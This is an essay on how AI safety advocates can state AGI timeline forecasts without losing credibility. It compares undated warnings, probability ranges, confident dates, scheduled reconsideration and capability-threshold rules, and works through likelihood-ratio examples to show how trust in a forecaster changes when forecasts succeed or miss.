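In 2023, soon after their warnings had reached a wide public, some people in the AI safety community thought AI capable of causing a catastrophe was probably more than ten years away. They feared that by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, and the community would lose its support just as the most dangerous period began. Others replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that nobody would think the warnings foolish. This reply is only partly convincing, because people who use an impressive product every day without harm may well decide that it is safe. The hacking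 incidents of 2026 make that less likely, since they gave the public an example of real harm.

Some AI companies promote their technology while warning about it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quotes an example in *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need at least tens of billions of dollars and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Such a statement could encourage investors to fund the company and also worry government officials. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, both groups may blame advocates who had nothing to sell. Independent advocates therefore have good reason to publish their own forecasts instead of repeating a company's.

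### Leaving out the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, refuse to name a year. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they distinguish "easy calls and hard calls" and call the exact date a hard one. They cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

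Szilard's letter, which Albert Einstein signed, did give a rough timing, though. It said that people could almost certainly achieve a nuclear chain reaction "in the immediate future". An official deciding what to do this year needs at least a rough timing like this.

Advocates can limit the damage from a wrong forecast partly by arguing from lead time. If it would take ten years to develop safety techniques, train inspectors and negotiate treaties, people should start once there is a serious chance of dangerous AI within ten years, even if it is probably 30 years away. Marcus, who thinks the short timelines are absurd, wants society to work much harder on AI safety because even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". This argument doesn't depend on when dangerous AI will arrive, so a missed date can't discredit it, and people who disagree about timelines can make it together.

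Critics object that nobody can show an undated warning to be false, because the person who gave it can always say the disaster is still coming. People who refuse to give dates also tend to imply them. Yudkowsky has an even-odds bet that the world will end by 2030, and readers who get a similar impression from his writing will hold him to that date.

Leaving out the date works best when advocates are asking for cheap precautions. A government can fund safety research without knowing when it will need the results, but it can hardly justify stopping an industry for years without some idea of how soon the danger would otherwise arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people must be able to act under uncertainty or they won't act at all. Their answer depends on their claim that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal, and a reader who thinks this unlikely will care much more about the date.

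Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are unstable. Between 2021 and 2023, the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2049 to 2033. This is a good reason to distrust any single year. But if forecasts are that poor, the shift toward earlier dates is also weak evidence that general AI is near.

### Giving probabilities

Ord would rather publish the whole range of dates. He uses Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood in March 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range, which leaves out the earliest 10% and latest 10%, ran from 2027 to after 2050.

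Ord imagined a policymaker who finally understood this and said that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. He considered that a much better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five. He also expected AI 2027's title to discredit some people during 2027, because so many media outlets had reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. This was his own judgment, not based on data about how audiences react.

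Ministers may treat a wide range of dates as permission to choose the one they like. Ord compares them with a mayor who hears that the volcano next to his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (August 2026) lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on among 14 common mistakes.

A broad forecast also protects advocates from making bad plans. Someone who is certain that AI will transform the world by 2028 has no reason to start a doctorate or build an organisation. Ord used to think it was too late to write another book. But he puts the chance of such a transformation within five years at about one in five, so by his reckoning a book that takes five years to have any effect keeps 80% of its expected value.

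### What a confident number costs

The probability a speaker gives matters as much as the date. Suppose a listener initially thinks a speaker and a rival are equally likely to have the better model of AI progress, and the rival gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. When that date passes, the listener should multiply the speaker's odds of having the better model by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability the speaker gave to what happened divided by the probability the rival gave to it.

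If human-level AI does not arrive, a speaker who said 30% had given this outcome a probability of 0.7, and the rival, who said 5%, had given it 0.95. The ratio of the speaker's probability to the rival's is 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. For a speaker who said 90%, it is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. If human-level AI does arrive, the ratio is 0.3/0.05, or 6, for the speaker who said 30% and 0.9/0.05, or 18, for the speaker who said 90%.

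| Speaker's forecast | Listener's trust if nothing arrives | Listener's trust if human-level AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% by the end of 2028 | Odds × 0.74: from 50% to 42% | Odds × 6: from 50% to 86% |
| 90% by the end of 2028 | Odds × 0.11: from 50% to 10% | Odds × 18: from 50% to 95% |

A speaker who gives a prediction a 90% chance instead of 30% gains nine percentage points of trust if it comes true and loses 32 if it doesn't. Amodei took this kind of risk in February 2025, when he said that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030.

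Exaggeration is especially risky. Suppose two speakers each forecast ten separate events and believe each has a 30% chance of happening, but one of them says 90% to get attention. A rival says 5% every time, and three of the ten events happen. The odds favoring the honest speaker over the rival grow about 25-fold, while the exaggerator's shrink by a factor of about 1,200.

### Stating short dates plainly

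Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told a reporter in 2025 that people were two years away from something they could lose control of. Advocates who make such predictions can argue that silence would be worse, because the world may not prepare for a catastrophe if they are right and say nothing, whereas they will look foolish if they speak and are wrong.

This is a good argument for speaking, but it gives little reason to leave out the probability, since "a 30% chance by 2028" is also an alarming warning. A false alarm is also worse than embarrassing, because a speaker who believes the chance is 30% thinks AI will more likely arrive after 2028, and he will need people to listen again then.

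Some speakers are sincerely confident. In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, the poster asked whether AI 2027 reflected a real belief in such a short timeline or was meant to scare people. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that he had honestly believed it. An advocate who thinks a date is 90% likely should say so and accept the risk, since a lower number would mislead the audience.

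In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges more people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe "loudly and often". He thinks listeners take a concern less seriously if the speaker seems ashamed of it. Some critics doubt that people who brief officials are often so timid. His advice is about the danger rather than its timing, so an advocate can follow it and still say openly that they don't know when the danger will arrive.

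Hedged warnings may not persuade people to act. Some campaigners argue that urgent political action needs confident language, and that only technical experts will punish them for overconfidence. Krishnan's anger over AI 2027 suggests that officials mind overconfidence too. In the road-salting experiment, warnings that included a probability did better, which is some evidence against the campaigners, though salting a road is a much smaller decision than restricting an industry.

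### When the audience hears only the year

AI 2027 hedged its timing. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the scenario's front page had a footnote about its authors' later medians. But in January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* was still correcting the press. One headline had promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The post replied that the authors were highly uncertain and could not confidently predict a specific year.

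When a title contains a year, few readers will remember a footnote that qualifies it. If AI still looks like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027, a title without a year would have served "AI 2027" better. One defender of the title argued that calling it "AI 2029" would not have helped in that case, which is probably true. "AI 2027" was also meant to have a companion scenario, "AI 2032". Publishing several scenarios, each set in a different year, would make it harder to mistake any one of them for the forecast.

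Lifland said on AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that giving people specific hypotheses is valuable, even unlikely ones. A detailed story can help readers find weak points in a government's plans, and it works just as well for this without a date.

Giving a probability may not solve the problem either. According to the LessWrong post, most people hear a 10% chance of disaster as either "never" or "certainly". A listener who hears 30% as a promise will judge a miss as harshly as if the speaker had said 90%. A stated probability still helps the speaker with listeners who check what he wrote, and those probably include the officials and researchers he most needs to persuade. He can also tie the number to a decision, for example by pointing out that people insure their houses against fire even though the chance of one is much lower than 10%.

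### Setting a date to reconsider

*Consider chilling out in 2028* also proposes that people who focus on AI catastrophe pause and seriously reconsider if 2028 comes and the situation feels basically as it did in 2025. The post compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. It suggests that emotional distress may have been driving some of the alarm, and argues that frightening people makes sense when a house is burning but exhausts them when it is sinking over decades.

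In the replies, critics mostly objected to the year. One wrote that most people with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so the proposal made no sense under about 80% of registered forecasts. A forecaster who gave AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2028 should hardly change their mind if it hasn't arrived by then.

Another critic preferred 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power will probably slow substantially by around 2030. This is a better way to choose a date, because much of AI's recent progress has come from spending more on computing. If that growth slows before the predicted AI arrives, a forecaster who relied on it will have lost a main reason to expect AI soon.

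A third pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about timing but hardly any about how dangerous superintelligence would be. People who reconsider should therefore change how urgently they act, but base their belief in the danger on other evidence.

People who replied also suggested signs to watch for before any deadline. Progress is probably slowing if AI companies' revenues stop growing, or if nobody wants to start building 5-gigawatt systems for training AI by 2027 or 2028. The post's own condition, that things feel the same, is much vaguer, as its author admitted. By December 2026, that condition already looked unlikely to be met.

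A critic can score each version of a forecast that changes every few months if the forecaster leaves the old ones online. Someone who says 30% for 2028, misses, and says 30% again for 2031 loses, with each miss, about a quarter of his odds against a rival who says 5%. Three misses would lower a listener's trust in him from 50% to 29%. It would take more than seven to do as much damage as one failed forecast of 90%.

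Lifland and Kokotajlo set a good example by grading AI 2027 in public. Grading by someone else, under rules fixed beforehand, would be better still and would also prevent disputes like the one DARPA and its researchers had over Harpy.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so programmers feared that important systems would fail when 1999 became 2000. They had been fixing the problem for more than a decade by the time the public noticed it, and governments spent billions. No disaster followed, and many people decided that the fear had been a panic. People could also dismiss a warning about AI if it succeeded in preventing harm.

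Suppose a warner puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 30%, and a sceptic puts it at 5%. A government then takes precautions that both agree will cut the risk by 80%, so the warner's estimate falls to 6% and the sceptic's to 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the odds that the warner was right rather than the sceptic should be multiplied by 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence against the warner, but he can't claim it as a success either.

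People who issue warnings could explain any failed prediction by saying that the warning changed what happened. If AI 2027's story does not come true, as the LessWrong post anticipates, its supporters could say this happened because the story went viral. Listeners should believe this only if someone can identify a precaution that the warning prompted and show what it changed. Y2K programmers could show people the dates they had corrected, and anyone could test an uncorrected computer by setting its clock forward.

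AI forecasters can make their forecasts checkable even if development slows by publishing two, one for development at full speed and one for a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues did part of this in November 2026, when they made their forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing progress. Forecasters could also predict what AI will be able to do after a given amount of computing power has gone into it. A pause would delay the test of that prediction but would not excuse an error in it.

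### Rules that wait for evidence

Some policies hardly depend on a date. A law could require developers to meet strict security standards before releasing any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without help. The requirement would apply in 2027 if that capability arrived then, and if it didn't arrive until 2045, the country would have spent very little on preparing early. This approach suits expensive measures. Cheap preparations that take years, such as designing the tests and training people to run them, can start now so that they are ready if the capability arrives soon.

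With rules like these, advocates have to choose the right threshold instead of the right date. They look alarmist if they set it too low, as The Future Society did when its proposal covered models already in public use, but a threshold set too high may take effect only after the damage is done. The test for the threshold may also miss a dangerous ability, and whoever wrote the rule can weaken it as models approach the threshold.

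Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a strong chance that nobody will know how near such AI is until it is too late for governments to act. If they are right, governments would have to set the threshold so low that the rule would often apply to harmless models. The public would then hear fewer false alarms about dates but more false alarms about what the latest model can do.
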